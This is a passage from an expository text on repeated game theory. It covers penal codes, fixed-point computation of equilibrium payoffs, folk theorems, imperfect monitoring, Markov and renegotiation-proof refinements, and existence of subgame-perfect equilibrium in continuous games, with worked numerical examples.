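Abreu calls the collection of worst equilibria an optimal penal code. In his words, there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime", because the same threat deters small and large deviations. The argument requires a worst equilibrium for each player, and Abreu shows that these exist with discounting.

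An analyst can also use the result to rule out a path. If a player's worst equilibrium doesn't deter a deviation, no other equilibrium will. In the duopoly, a firm can always get 0 by producing nothing, so no equilibrium gives it less. To share the monopoly profit, the firms therefore need 18 ≥ (1 − δ) × 20.25, so δ must be at least 0.11.

MIT OpenCourseWare shows that firms can almost reach this limit if the price can't fall below zero and each unit costs a little to produce. Suppose δ is 0.2 and the cost per unit is 0.01. After a deviation, the firms produce 12 units each for three periods and then return to 3. During this price war, the price is zero and each firm loses 0.12 per period. A firm could avoid the loss by producing nothing, but the war would then start again. At the start of the war, a firm's later profits only just outweigh its losses, so its average payoff is close to 0.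 A firm's average payoff from then on rises with each period of the war, so the analyst only has to check the first.

Punishments that treat firms differently are harder to characterize than symmetric ones. Abreu wrote in 1986 that the best asymmetric punishments had a complicated structure, which he could not describe as fully.

### Computing equilibrium payoffs as a fixed point

For a given δ, we can also look for all equilibrium payoffs at once. In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) developed a method that treats later payoffs as promises. Let W be a set of possible continuation payoffs. A payoff is supportable by W if the players can reach it by choosing actions now and promising continuation payoffs from W after each possible result, such that nobody gains by choosing a different action. W is self-generating if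 every payoff in W is supportable by W.

Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, uses a prisoner's dilemma as an example. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 2 and the other gets −1. Let δ be 1/2 and W contain only the payoff pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

- W supports (0, 0), because both players can defect now and expect (0, 0) whatever happens.
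- W supports (1, 1) if both cooperate now and expect (1, 1) afterwards, with (0, 0) as the continuation if anyone defects. A player who defects gets 2 now and 0 later, an average of 1, so there is no gain.

W is therefore self-generating, and both pairs are equilibrium payoffs because players can fulfill each promise by choosing suitable actions in the next period and making new promises from W, and so on forever. W also supports (1.5, 0), with player 1 defecting and player 2 cooperating in the first period, and both cooperating afterwards. If player 2 defects in the first period, both defect from then on.

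The set of all equilibrium payoffs is the largest self-generating set. We can approach it from outside by starting with a set that is certainly large enough, keeping only the payoffs that it supports, and repeating the step. For example, suppose δ is 0.2 in the duopoly, the firms always produce the same amount as each other, the price stays above zero, and public randomization is available. We start with every payoff from 0 to 18:

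| Step | Lowest payoff | Highest payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 18 |
| 1 | 8.67 | 18 |
| 2 | 11.48 | 18 |
| 3 | 12.52 | 17.96 |
| Limit | 13.28 | 17.83 |

At each step, a narrower range of promised payoffs weakens incentives, which narrows the range again. The limit is a fixed point, where promises from within the range support exactly the payoffs in that range. The two ends of this limiting range are the payoffs from the stick-and-carrot strategy with 3.29 and 4.71 units.

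If payoffs differ between players, the computer must track a set in several dimensions. Kenneth Judd, Şevin Yeltekin and James Conklin approximated it in 2003 with polytopes, shapes with flat sides. Dilip Abreu and Yuliy Sannikov later sped up the two-player case by limiting the number of corners. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (2024) covers players who see only a signal of each other's actions. These methods work for a fixed δ, while many theorems describe only what happens as δ approaches 1. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) points out that if δ is the probability that the players will meet again, an analyst can't assume it is as high as a theorem requires.

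The calculation is simpler if players can pay each other. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*, show that the payoff set of an n-player game is then determined by n + 1 numbers: the highest total payoff and each player's lowest payoff. Payments also help when one player is more tempted to deviate than another. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 4 to player 1 and 2 to player 2, mutual defection pays 0 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and defecting alone pays 5 to player 1 or 6 to player 2. Without payments, trigger strategies require a δ of at least 0.2 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2. If player 1 pays 3 to player 2 after each period of cooperation, a δ of 0.5 is enough for both.

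Some real cartels have used such payments. Members of the citric acid and lysine cartels who sold more than their quota had to buy from their competitors in the following period.

### The folk theorem with two players and with more

Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem shows that in a two-player game, any feasible average payoffs above the minmax can result from a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough, meaning δ is close enough to 1. Unlike Benoit and Krishna's theorem for finite games, this doesn't require the stage game to have several equilibria. Nash equilibrium allows the same payoffs, so requiring threats to be credible rules out almost nothing in the limit. *Nash and perfect equilibria of discounted repeated games* (1990) gives conditions under which the two sets of payoffs coincide at some δ below 1.

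With three or more players, joint punishment may be impossible, since the actions that hold player 1 to their minmax payoff may not hold players 2 and 3 to theirs. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore reward the punishers, much as Benoît and Krishna's plan does in the early periods of a long finite game. The players hold a deviator to the minmax payoff for a while, then move to a new path for the rest of the game. This path gives the deviator less than the original path did and gives each of the others slightly more than they would get if they had been the one punished.

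Suppose punishing someone lowers a player's payoff by 5 per period for ten periods, or about 50 in total, and the player is rewarded with an extra 0.1 in every period afterwards. If the discount factor δ is 0.999, the reward is worth about 99, so the player does better by punishing. As δ approaches 1, the value of the reward grows without bound, while the loss from punishing never exceeds 50.

Rewarding the punishers without also rewarding the deviator is possible only if the players' payoffs can differ. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, each of three players chooses one of two actions, and all three get 1 if they all match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions. Nevertheless, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average below 1/4:

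1. At least two of the three players choose the first action with probability 1/2 or more, or at least two choose it with probability 1/2 or less. The remaining player can match them both with probability at least 1/4.
2. Let a be the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium. In the first period of an equilibrium that pays a, some player can therefore get at least 1/4 by deviating, and will get at least a afterwards.
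3. The deviation must not be profitable, so a ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δa, which means that a is at least 1/4. If the equilibria only come arbitrarily close to a, the same bound follows.

Fudenberg and Maskin excluded such games by requiring that all players' payoffs can vary independently. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, showed that it is enough that no two players have equivalent payoffs. Suppose three players' payoffs always add up to 1. They can't vary independently, because any two determine the third. But the players can still use the payoffs (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to punish player 1, (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) to punish player 2 and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to punish player 3. These are enough for the construction because each player gets less from his or her own punishment than from the other two.

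Abreu, Dutta and Smith also proved that their condition is necessary in a broad class of games. If each player's minmax payoff is attainable without pushing any other player below theirs, this class consists of the games in which no two players can be held to their minmax payoffs at the same time. Outside this class, the folk theorem may hold even for players with equivalent payoffs, as it does in any two-player game.

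Punishments are also harder to enforce when punishers must randomize, as in matching pennies. The other players see only which action was played, so a punisher could secretly favor the one with the higher immediate payoff. The plan can prevent this by adjusting later payoffs to keep the punisher indifferent between the actions. If one action gives a punisher 1 more than another now, choosing it must reduce that player's later payoffs by an amount worth 1 now.

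### When players see only a public signal

Firms often see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may then mean that a rival has cheated or merely that demand is weak. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyzes a strategy for cartels in this situation. Firms restrict output until the price falls below a chosen level, produce the Cournot quantities for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict output again.

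If all firms follow the plan, they know that a low price comes from weak demand and that nobody has cheated. In Bagwell's example, a follower with similar knowledge ignored the signal. Here, each firm expects the others to raise their output after a low price, so raising its own is a best response. Without these price wars, firms would have no reason to limit their output in normal times.

A player's own past actions are private in these games, so often the only subgame is the whole game. Theorists instead use perfect public equilibrium, in which players base their actions only on past public signals and their strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every sequence of signals. As Levin notes, this gives players no incentive to use private information, because when the others respond only to public signals, a player's memory of his or her own actions doesn't affect what they will do. Perfect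 public equilibrium is the same as subgame-perfect equilibrium when actions are perfectly visible, and the fixed-point method works for it too.

Noise can lower the payoffs players can achieve, however patient they are. Suppose the players in Levin's prisoner's dilemma see a good signal 90 percent of the time if both cooperate, but only 50 percent of the time if one defects. A player who defects gains 1 and raises the chance of a bad signal by 40 percentage points. To deter defection, a bad signal must reduce each player's later payoffs by at least 1/0.4 = 2.5. Bad signals still arrive 10 percent of the time when both cooperate, so each player loses an average of at least 0.25 per period. If the players always share the punishment equally, neither can average more than 0.75, compared with 1 under perfect observation.

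The loss is unavoidable here because the signal doesn't show who defected, so the players have to punish both. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that patient players can do much better if the signals distinguish one player's deviations from another's. They can then shift later payoffs from the likely deviator to the others, so that a false alarm redistributes payoffs instead of destroying them. If some further conditions also hold, patient players can get as close as they like to any payoffs the folk theorem allows.

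Players who see only a noisy public signal of each other's actions generally can't reach the most efficient payoffs exactly. If a payoff is an extreme point of the feasible set, the players can average it only by getting it in every period. Their later payoffs then can't depend on the signal, so nothing deters a deviation.

In large groups, cooperation also depends on how much information the signals can carry about each player. Wolitzky and a co-author (2023) found that cooperation is impossible if players discount the future heavily relative to this information. If players discount the future little relative to it, and every player is equally likely to be monitored in each period, a folk theorem holds.

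### Punishing after a statistical test

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) builds statistical tests into the strategies of a repeated game. The players agree to randomize with certain probabilities but see only the actions drawn, so they test whether those actions fit the agreed probabilities. If a test suggests that someone isn't randomizing as agreed, the players switch permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game.

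The first test runs continuously. In each period, it takes the player's past frequency of choosing the observed action, adjusts it slightly, and divides it by the agreed probability of that action. It then multiplies the ratios from all periods so far, and punishment begins when the product exceeds a set limit. With two players, a limit of 40 keeps the chance of ever punishing honest players below 5 percent, however long they play.

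Suppose a player has agreed to choose A and B with equal probability. If the player always chooses A, the product passes 40 in the ninth period. If the player chooses A 60 percent of the time, detection typically takes about 300 periods. The players therefore need to be more patient to deter smaller deviations.

A player with a good record can cheat for some time without failing this test. After choosing A and B equally often for 1,000 periods, a player can choose A about 125 times in a row before the product reaches 40. The strategies are therefore not subgame perfect. Capitaine and colleagues prove only that they form an approximate Nash equilibrium against deviations that use the same probabilities in every period.

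The second test divides the game into blocks and compares the frequencies in each block with the agreed probabilities. Each block starts afresh, so a good record in one block doesn't protect a player in later ones. With this test, no deviation of any kind gains a player more than a small amount after all but a small share of the histories that are likely to occur. The strategies are subgame perfect in this approximate sense.

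However, the risk of a false alarm returns in every block, so permanent punishment will eventually begin even if everyone is honest. Longer blocks delay this but give cheaters more time. With two players, two actions and a tolerance of 0.1 for the total difference in frequencies, blocks of 2,000 periods keep the chance of a false alarm below 0.04 percent per block. A player could then cheat for up to 2,000 periods before the other responds, so the test deters cheating only if payoffs 2,000 periods away still matter almost as much as payoffs now.

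## Narrowing the set of history-dependent equilibria

Suppose two patient players repeat a prisoner's dilemma forever. In each round, both get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, and a player who defects alone gets 3 while the other gets −1. By the folk theorem, there are subgame-perfect equilibria in which they always cooperate, always defect, or cooperate only in odd-numbered rounds. An economist could therefore use subgame perfection to explain any of these patterns afterwards, but not to predict which one would occur.

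Theorists have therefore proposed further conditions for equilibria. Each rules out some of the ways past moves can influence later play and requires an assumption about the players that subgame perfection does not.

### Markov perfect equilibrium

The most widely used condition lets behavior depend on the past only where the past still affects payoffs or the available actions. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, call these Markov strategies. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every player uses a Markov strategy.

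A sorting of histories into classes is consistent if, whenever the other players treat histories in the same class alike, each player ranks his or her own plans the same way after every history in that class. Maskin and Tirole prove that in a wide range of games one consistent sorting is coarser than all the others. Markov strategies treat histories in the same class of this coarsest sorting alike.

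They also give a simpler test, which groups two histories together if they leave the same actions available and if each player's payoffs after one equal those after the other, multiplied by a positive number, plus an amount that depends at most on what the others do in the current period. By this test, player 2 may not reward the favor before the matching game, because the favor only subtracts a constant from player 1's payoff. Prepaying the lawyer may still affect later play, because it changes which option is better for the plaintiff.

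In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, past moves only add a constant to each player's total payoff. The players must therefore ignore them, so defecting today raises a player's payoff by 1 without lowering later payoffs. Both players defect in every period, however patient they are.

Past moves still matter if they change the conditions players face later. Gitmez (2017), in *Recitation 5 Notes*, considers two fishermen who share a stock of fish. For example, suppose the stock is 1,100 tons, whatever they leave grows by 20 percent before the next season, δ is 0.9, and each man's payoff in a season is the natural logarithm of his catch. In one Markov perfect equilibrium, each catches one eleventh of the stock, or 100 tons. Catching an extra ton adds 1/100 to a man's payoff now. It also reduces the remaining 900 tons, and therefore each of his later catches, by one part in 900. After discounting,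 this lowers his later payoffs by a total of 9/900, which equals the 1/100 he gains now, so he has no reason to change his catch.

If one man takes 200 tons instead, next season's stock is 960 tons rather than 1,080, and each man catches about 87 tons rather than 98. A disease that killed the same number of fish would have the same effect. Together the men catch 18 percent of the stock each season, although both would be better off with 10 percent. Threatening to return to 18 percent would be enough to keep them at 10, but that threat depends on how much each man caught in earlier seasons.

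Gitmez points out that if the stock grows by a fixed percentage, its exact size can reveal whether someone has overfished, so a rule such as "catch everything tomorrow unless exactly 137 fish are left" counts as a Markov strategy. Random growth sometimes closes this loophole, but no general result guarantees it. A fishery with a continuous range of catches also has infinitely many actions. Greinecker (2009) proved in *Payoff-Relevant States in Dynamic Games with Infinite Action Spaces* that the coarsest sorting exists and is unique in such games.

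Maskin and Tirole defend the restriction to Markov strategies partly on practical grounds, since it reduces the number of equilibria and makes models easier to estimate from data. They also argue that these strategies are the simplest that rational players could use. A player whose opponents all ignore irrelevant history loses nothing by ignoring it too.

Ariel Rubinstein doubted that Markov strategies are simple behavior. Suppose a bargainer's strategy is to demand 50 percent, but he has demanded 60 percent 17 times in a row. Under the Markov assumption, his opponent still expects him to demand 50 percent next time. Maskin and Tirole replied that the opponent in this example must be unsure of the bargainer's preferences, and that a model with this uncertainty would let the opponent's beliefs change.

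Another difficulty is that tiny changes in payoffs can make every past move relevant, in which case the Markov restriction excludes no equilibria. Maskin and Tirole answer that small causes should have small effects. They prove that after a slight change in the payoffs of a typical game, there is still an equilibrium close to the original Markov one, and they propose focusing on such equilibria.

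### Short memories and small shocks

In *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) derive Markov behavior from limits on what players know. In one of their examples, a long-lived incumbent faces a new entrant each period, and each entrant sees only what happened in the previous period.

With the payoffs of the entry game and a δ of 0.9, the following strategies keep every entrant out:

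- The incumbent fights any entrant with probability 2/3, so entrants expect 0 from entering and are indifferent.
- Entrants stay out unless the incumbent accommodated someone in the previous period. In that case, the next entrant comes in with probability 0.37.

After entry, accommodating gains the incumbent 1 now but creates a 37 percent chance of losing 3 in the next period. The present value of this expected loss is 1, so the incumbent is indifferent as well.

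Now suppose each firm's payoff also has a small random part, which changes every period and which only that firm knows. Exact ties then almost never occur, and the equilibrium unravels:

1. The next entrant will not know what happened before the current period, so those earlier events have no bearing on the incumbent's choice. Without ties, the incumbent ignores them.
2. The current entrant therefore faces the same response whether or not the incumbent accommodated last time. Without ties, the entrant ignores last period's outcome too.
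3. Fighting no longer deters anyone, so the incumbent accommodates and every entrant comes in.

An equilibrium is purifiable if, when random terms are added to the payoffs, some equilibrium of the resulting game approaches it as those terms shrink to zero. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that every purifiable equilibrium is Markov if players move one at a time and all but one have limited memory. In an earlier version of the paper, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2010) reached the same conclusion for strategies that depend only on a fixed number of past periods.

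The proof fails when players move simultaneously. Suppose the entrant stays out and the incumbent fights as long as both did so last time, and otherwise they play "enter" and "accommodate". With suitable payoffs, each strictly prefers to follow this plan when the other does, so small shocks don't disturb it. The proof therefore doesn't cover the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the Markov restriction rules out the most equilibria. A permanent public record of whether the incumbent has ever accommodated would also make the threat to fight work again. Bhaskar and colleagues consider the Markov assumption better suited to entry, exit and investment decisions than to day-to-day competition in prices or quantities.

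### Would the players cancel the punishment?

A threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but carrying it out gives both players 0 in every period instead of the 2 they could get by cooperating. If they can talk, one of them will suggest cooperating again, and a player who expects this has no reason to fear the threat.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never prescribes a continuation that is worse for both players than another continuation of the same equilibrium. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently proposed the same condition. An equilibrium that uses permanent defection as a punishment fails this condition because the punishment payoffs of (0, 0) are worse for both players than (2, 2).

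Cooperation survives if the punishment benefits the victim, who then would not agree to cancel it. For example, if player 1 defects, player 1 must then cooperate for one period while player 2 defects, after which both cooperate again. If player 1 refuses, the punishment starts over. With δ = 0.9, the average payoffs at the start of the punishment are 1.7 for player 1 and 2.1 for player 2.

Defecting raises player 1's payoff by 1 now and lowers it by 3 in the next period, both in normal times and during the punishment, so the plan works if δ is at least 1/3. Punishing with permanent defection requires the same minimum δ. Van Damme's (1989) *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* found that renegotiation does not make cooperation harder to sustain in this game.

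Farrell and Maskin generalize this punishment. Patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax if, for each player, some pair of actions keeps that player's payoff below the original level, even if he or she plays a best response, and gives the other player at least as much as before. Except in borderline cases, this condition is also necessary. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (2017) corrects a mistake in the proof that the condition is sufficient.

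In the duopoly with a price of 12 − Q, the stick-and-carrot plan fails the test because both firms would rather skip the period in which they produce 5 units each. They can instead require a cheater to shut down for one period while the other firm produces 6 units and earns the full monopoly profit of 36. This works if δ is at least 0.5. Renegotiation limits how unequally the firms can share that profit. Each must get more than 4 of the 36, since a firm with 32 or more would lose too much by punishing its rival.

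Even the equilibrium in which players always defect passes the weak test, because all its continuations are identical. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a strong version, in which no continuation may be worse for both players than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. With patient players, this leaves only efficient payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, meaning that no other outcome would be better for both players. But some games have no equilibrium that passes the strong test, including a duopoly where patient firms sell identical products and compete on price.

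Bernheim and Ray proposed a different strengthening that always has a solution. Other theorists have offered definitions of their own, some of which let an original agreement remain in force as a social norm after the players renegotiate. Farrell and Maskin also doubt that their concepts suit games with three or more players, where a smaller group might make its own agreement.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study an expert who repeatedly advises a decision-maker with different interests. In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, the expert tells the truth because the decision-maker would never listen again after a single lie. Since ignoring the expert can leave both worse off, they would agree to cancel the punishment.

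Suppose half of all projects are good. An official knows whether each project is good, and a minister decides whether to approve it. The minister gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, while the official gets 1 for every approval. If the official is honest and the minister always decides correctly, the minister averages 1 and the official averages 0.5.

No renegotiation-proof punishment can support this outcome. The minister would have to get 1 during the punishment too, which requires deciding correctly every time, and correct decisions do not hurt the official. The minister therefore has to concede something in normal times, for example by approving bad projects with probability m. After a lie, the minister can stop approving bad projects and instead reject good ones with probability m. The minister loses m/2 in both cases.

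During the punishment, the official can get at most 1 − m by calling every project good. In normal times the official gets 0.5 + m/2, so the punishment deters lies only if m is above 1/3. No other punishment works better, so the minister's average stays below 5/6. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove in general that the decision-maker cannot get close to the best subgame-perfect payoff. In a standard model with a continuous range of actions, the decision-maker's maximum payoff falls as the expert becomes more biased.

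### Strategies that work for every high discount factor

An equilibrium built for a discount factor δ of 0.9 may fail if δ is actually 0.95. Players often cannot know δ so precisely, for instance when it depends on future interest rates or on how long their relationship will last. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) therefore require that the same strategies remain an equilibrium for all discount factors above some threshold, even if the players' discount factors differ. They name the concept after David Blackwell, who introduced this kind of requirement for single decision-makers in 1962.

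Most of the plans we have built remain equilibria over a range of δ. The stick-and-carrot plan in the duopoly, for example, works for every δ from about 0.28 upward. A plan can fail this test when players must randomize between actions with different immediate payoffs. Suppose one action gives a player 1 less now. When δ is 0.9, a bonus of about 1.11 in the next period exactly offsets that loss. When δ is 0.95, the same bonus is worth more than 1 now, so the player no longer randomizes.

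Spreading the bonus over many periods does not help. Let D₀ be the difference in current payoff between two actions, and D₁, D₂ and so on the expected differences in later periods. The player is indifferent if

D₀ + D₁δ + D₂δ² + … = 0

If this holds for every δ in some interval, every difference must be zero, including D₀. Players in a Blackwell equilibrium therefore randomize only among actions that give them the same payoff in the current period.

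This weakens some punishments. In one of Cavounidis and colleagues' examples, player 2 could hold player 1 to a payoff of 1/2 by mixing L and R equally, but R always gives player 2 a higher payoff than L. The harshest mixture that player 2 is willing to use holds player 1 to 3/4, and the harshest punishment without mixing holds player 1 to 1. The lowest payoff that such restricted punishments can impose replaces the minmax payoff. If players see each other's actions perfectly and their payoffs can vary independently, patient players can reach any feasible payoffs above this new minimum. The restriction therefore removes little in these games, and it leaves the range of payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma unchanged.

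The restriction has more effect when players see only a public signal. In almost all such games without public randomization, players can use only pure actions or equilibria of the stage game. Under any other plan, later play must depend on the signal to deter someone from deviating. Two actions usually lead to different signal probabilities, so a player who is indifferent between them at one discount factor δ will then prefer one of them at another.

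In the same prisoner's dilemma, suppose a good signal appears with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both defect. If the players share payoffs equally and never randomize, each can average at most 1. By secretly randomizing and defecting about 5 percent of the time, each could get 1.04, because a player's defection is much easier to detect when the other is defecting too. Reaching 1.04 requires bonuses matched exactly to δ, so no Blackwell equilibrium achieves it. If the signals are informative enough and some technical conditions hold, patient players can still reach a wide range of payoffs using pure actions.

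The case for the requirement is weaker when δ reflects only the players' impatience, since people presumably know how impatient they are. Cavounidis and colleagues also leave open which equilibria would survive small random shocks to payoffs, which might give players another reason to randomize.

### What an analyst has to believe

| Restriction | What the analyst must believe | What remains in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with patient players |
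| --- | --- | --- |
| Markov perfection | Players respond only to what still affects payoffs, and the model includes everything that does. | Permanent defection |
| Weak renegotiation-proofness | Players can talk after any deviation, and will drop a punishment if another part of their agreement is better for both. | All feasible payoffs above the minmax, but only with punishments that the victim wants to carry out |
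| Strong renegotiation-proofness | Players will also switch to a different agreement if it is better for both and passes the weak test. | Only efficient payoffs |
| Blackwell equilibrium | The strategies have to work without exact knowledge of δ. | All feasible payoffs above the minmax, without randomizing |

Markov perfection and strong renegotiation-proofness give opposite answers in this game. The Markov assumption fits players who never develop a shared understanding of what past moves mean, such as successive managers who know little about their predecessors' dealings. Renegotiation-proofness fits partners who talk often and can rebuild an agreement after a betrayal. To choose between them, an analyst needs evidence beyond the payoffs about how the players communicate and what they remember.

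## Games that have no subgame-perfect equilibrium or resist computation

The restrictions in the previous section are ways to choose among equilibria that exist. Finite games always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium if players may randomize, but many economic models let players choose any price, quantity or share from a continuous range. A tiny change in an earlier move can then make a later player jump from one best response to another, which may leave the earlier player without a best choice.

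### Breaking ties in a continuous game

In the ultimatum game with whole percentages, player 1 ended up with either 100 or, if player 2 would refuse an offer of nothing, 99. The equilibrium with 99 disappears if player 1 can claim any share, including fractions of a percent. Player 2 accepts every claim below 100, so if player 2 would refuse a claim of 100, player 1 would want to claim the largest number below 100, which doesn't exist. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 claims everything and player 2 accepts, although player 2 would do no worse by refusing. Rasmusen calls this the open-set problem.

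Harris (1985), in *Existence and Characterization of Perfect Equilibrium in Games of Perfect Information*, proved that a suitable way of breaking ties always exists if a game without chance moves meets three conditions:

- **The set of histories is compact.** Roughly, choices are bounded and the set includes its own limits. A player who receives whatever number below 1 he names has no best choice.
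- **Payoffs are continuous.** Nearly identical plays of the game give nearly identical payoffs.
- **Options do not appear suddenly.** Any action available after one history has close counterparts after nearby histories.

For an example where only the third condition fails, suppose player 1 names a number x from 0 to 1 and keeps x, but player 2 can confiscate it if x is exactly 1. Player 2 would do so, so player 1 wants to name a number as close to 1 as possible without reaching it.

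The proof resembles Seven's backward pass for finite games. At each history, we look for an outcome that gives the player to move at least β, the most they can guarantee themselves. With a continuum of actions, perhaps no action guarantees β, but some guarantee amounts ever closer to it. Under Harris's conditions, the outcomes of these actions have a limit that is a possible equilibrium outcome and gives the player at least β. In the ultimatum game, the outcomes of claiming 99, 99.9, 99.99 and so on converge to a claim of 100 that player 2 accepts.

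In *Equilibrium existence for large perfect information games*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2016) later proved existence with an algorithm that works the same way whether or not the game ends.

### Two players in each of two stages

Simultaneous moves can leave a game with no equilibrium at all, as Harris, Reny and Robson (1995) found in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information*. Myerson and Reny (2015), in *Sequential Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Types and Actions*, describe their game as follows:

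- Player 1 picks a number a from −1 to 1. At the same time, player 2 picks L or R.
- Players 3 and 4 see both choices. Each then picks L, which pays −a, or R, which pays a.
- Player 2 tries to match player 3. Picking L brings player 2 a payoff of 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, while picking R brings 2 or −2.
- Player 1 gains |a| if players 2 and 3 fail to match and loses |a| if they match. Player 1 also loses 10 if players 3 and 4 disagree, and loses a² in any case.

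Players 3 and 4 both pick L if a is negative and R if it is positive. Player 1 can therefore control player 3's choice and wants player 2 to guess it wrongly.

Suppose first that player 1 has to choose from a grid of numbers spaced 1/m apart, without 0. Myerson and Reny's 2014 draft of the same paper gives the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Player 1 picks 1/m or −1/m with equal probability, and player 2 picks L or R with equal probability. On a grid of tenths, player 1 chooses between 0.1 and −0.1 and gets −0.01 on average. As the grid becomes finer, three things happen:

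1. On every grid, the sign of a has two functions. It is unpredictable, so player 2 can only guess, and it tells players 3 and 4 which action to take, so they always agree.
2. As the steps shrink, a approaches 0. Players 3 and 4 still both pick L half the time and both pick R half the time.
3. In the limit a is 0 and has no sign. Players 3 and 4 are now indifferent, but they have nothing to coordinate on. If each randomizes evenly, they disagree half the time, which costs player 1 an average of 5.

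No other equilibrium can take the place of this limit. Let q be the probability that player 2 picks L.

- If q is above 1/2, player 1's best choice is a = q − 1/2, which is positive. Player 3 then picks R, so player 2 should always pick R, which contradicts q being above 1/2.
- If q is below 1/2, player 1 picks a negative number, player 3 picks L, and player 2 should always pick L.
- If q is exactly 1/2, any a other than 0 gives player 1 an average of −a². Player 1 can get as close to 0 as desired, so must choose a = 0 and get exactly 0 there. Players 3 and 4 must therefore never disagree. Since they choose independently, they must pick one fixed action after player 2's L and one fixed action after R. Player 2 then gets 1 or −1 from L and 2 or −2 from R. These are never equal, so player 2 would not randomize.

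The failure is small in the sense that the game still has an approximate equilibrium. If player 1 mixes evenly between 0.01 and −0.01, and players 3 and 4 randomize evenly after a = 0, no player can gain more than 0.0001 by deviating.

This requires two players in each stage. Harris (1990) explains in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Games with Simultaneous Moves* that a single player in the second stage could randomize among tied actions in whatever proportion the first stage required. A single player in the first stage could pick the best of the possible outcomes.

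### A coin that everyone sees

Now suppose everyone sees a coin land after the first stage. If a is 0, players 3 and 4 both pick L after heads and R after tails. Player 2 can't predict the coin and expects 0 from either action, so she may pick each action half the time. Player 1 gets 0 by choosing a = 0 and −a² by choosing anything else. These strategies are subgame perfect. The coin has to land after players 1 and 2 have moved, because otherwise player 2 would know what player 3 would do.

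The coin does not affect anyone's payoffs or options, but the game has an equilibrium only if players 3 and 4 respond to it. A Markov restriction, which requires players to ignore everything that no longer affects payoffs, would therefore exclude every equilibrium of this game.

Harris had found the same problem earlier in a game with three stages. Two punters choose how much to drug a pair of greyhounds, the dogs choose how fast to run, and two referees each name a winner. Each punter wants both referees to name his dog, and wants to use as little of the drug as possible. With any amount of the drug, the dogs' times are random, so the referees agree on the faster dog and each punter has an even chance. With no drug, the dogs always tie. The referees can then be certain to agree only if they always name the same dog, so the other dog's punter would rather use a little of the drug. Letting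 the referees toss a coin after a tie restores the equilibrium.

Harris and colleagues proved that public randomization restores the existence of subgame-perfect equilibrium in a large class of continuous games, and they argue that no smaller robust change to the equilibrium concept would restore it. *Existence of subgame perfect equilibrium with public randomization* (Robson and Reny, 2002) gives a shorter proof that tracks equilibrium payoffs instead of equilibrium paths.

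Sometimes the players' own randomizing can replace public signals. Manelli (2002), in *Subgame perfect equilibria in stage games*, shows that a game has an equilibrium without public signals if the version with signals has one in which, at every stage, at least two players randomize so that no single action has positive probability. The game with players 3 and 4 doesn't meet this condition, because player 1 picks 0 for certain and player 2 has only two actions.

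Harris also showed that equilibria on ever finer grids always lead to an equilibrium of the continuous game with public signals. *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games* (Myerson and Reny, 2020) shows that grids are less reliable if players don't see everything. In its example, player 1 picks a number x from 0 to 1. Player 2 then sees x with probability 1/4 and x² with probability 3/4, and guesses whether the number shown is x or x². Player 1 gets a payoff of 1 if player 2 guesses "x".

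On a grid of tenths, player 1 can pick 0.9. Player 2 then sees either 0.9 or its square, 0.81, and always guesses correctly, so player 1 gets 1/4 on average. In the continuous game, player 1 could instead pick 0.949, whose square is about 0.9, and fool player 2 three times out of four. Player 2 would therefore not trust the signal, and player 1 gets 0 in every Nash equilibrium, a result that does not appear on any grid, however fine.

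### Chance moves that can replace the coin

Harris's 1985 theorem excludes chance moves. Luttmer and Mariotti (2003), in a comment published under the same title as the 1995 paper, found that chance can eliminate every equilibrium even if players move one at a time. He and Sun (2020), in *Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information*, present the game this way:

1. Player 1 chooses a₁ from 0 to 1. Player 2 sees it and chooses a₂ from 0 to 1.
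2. Chance draws a number x between −r and r, with all values equally likely, where r = 2 − a₁ − a₂.
3. Players 3 and 4 move in turn. If x is negative, their best responses give player 1 a payoff of 2a₁ and player 2 a payoff of a₂. If x is positive, players 1 and 2 get a₁ and 2a₂. If x is 0, players 3 and 4 can be indifferent.

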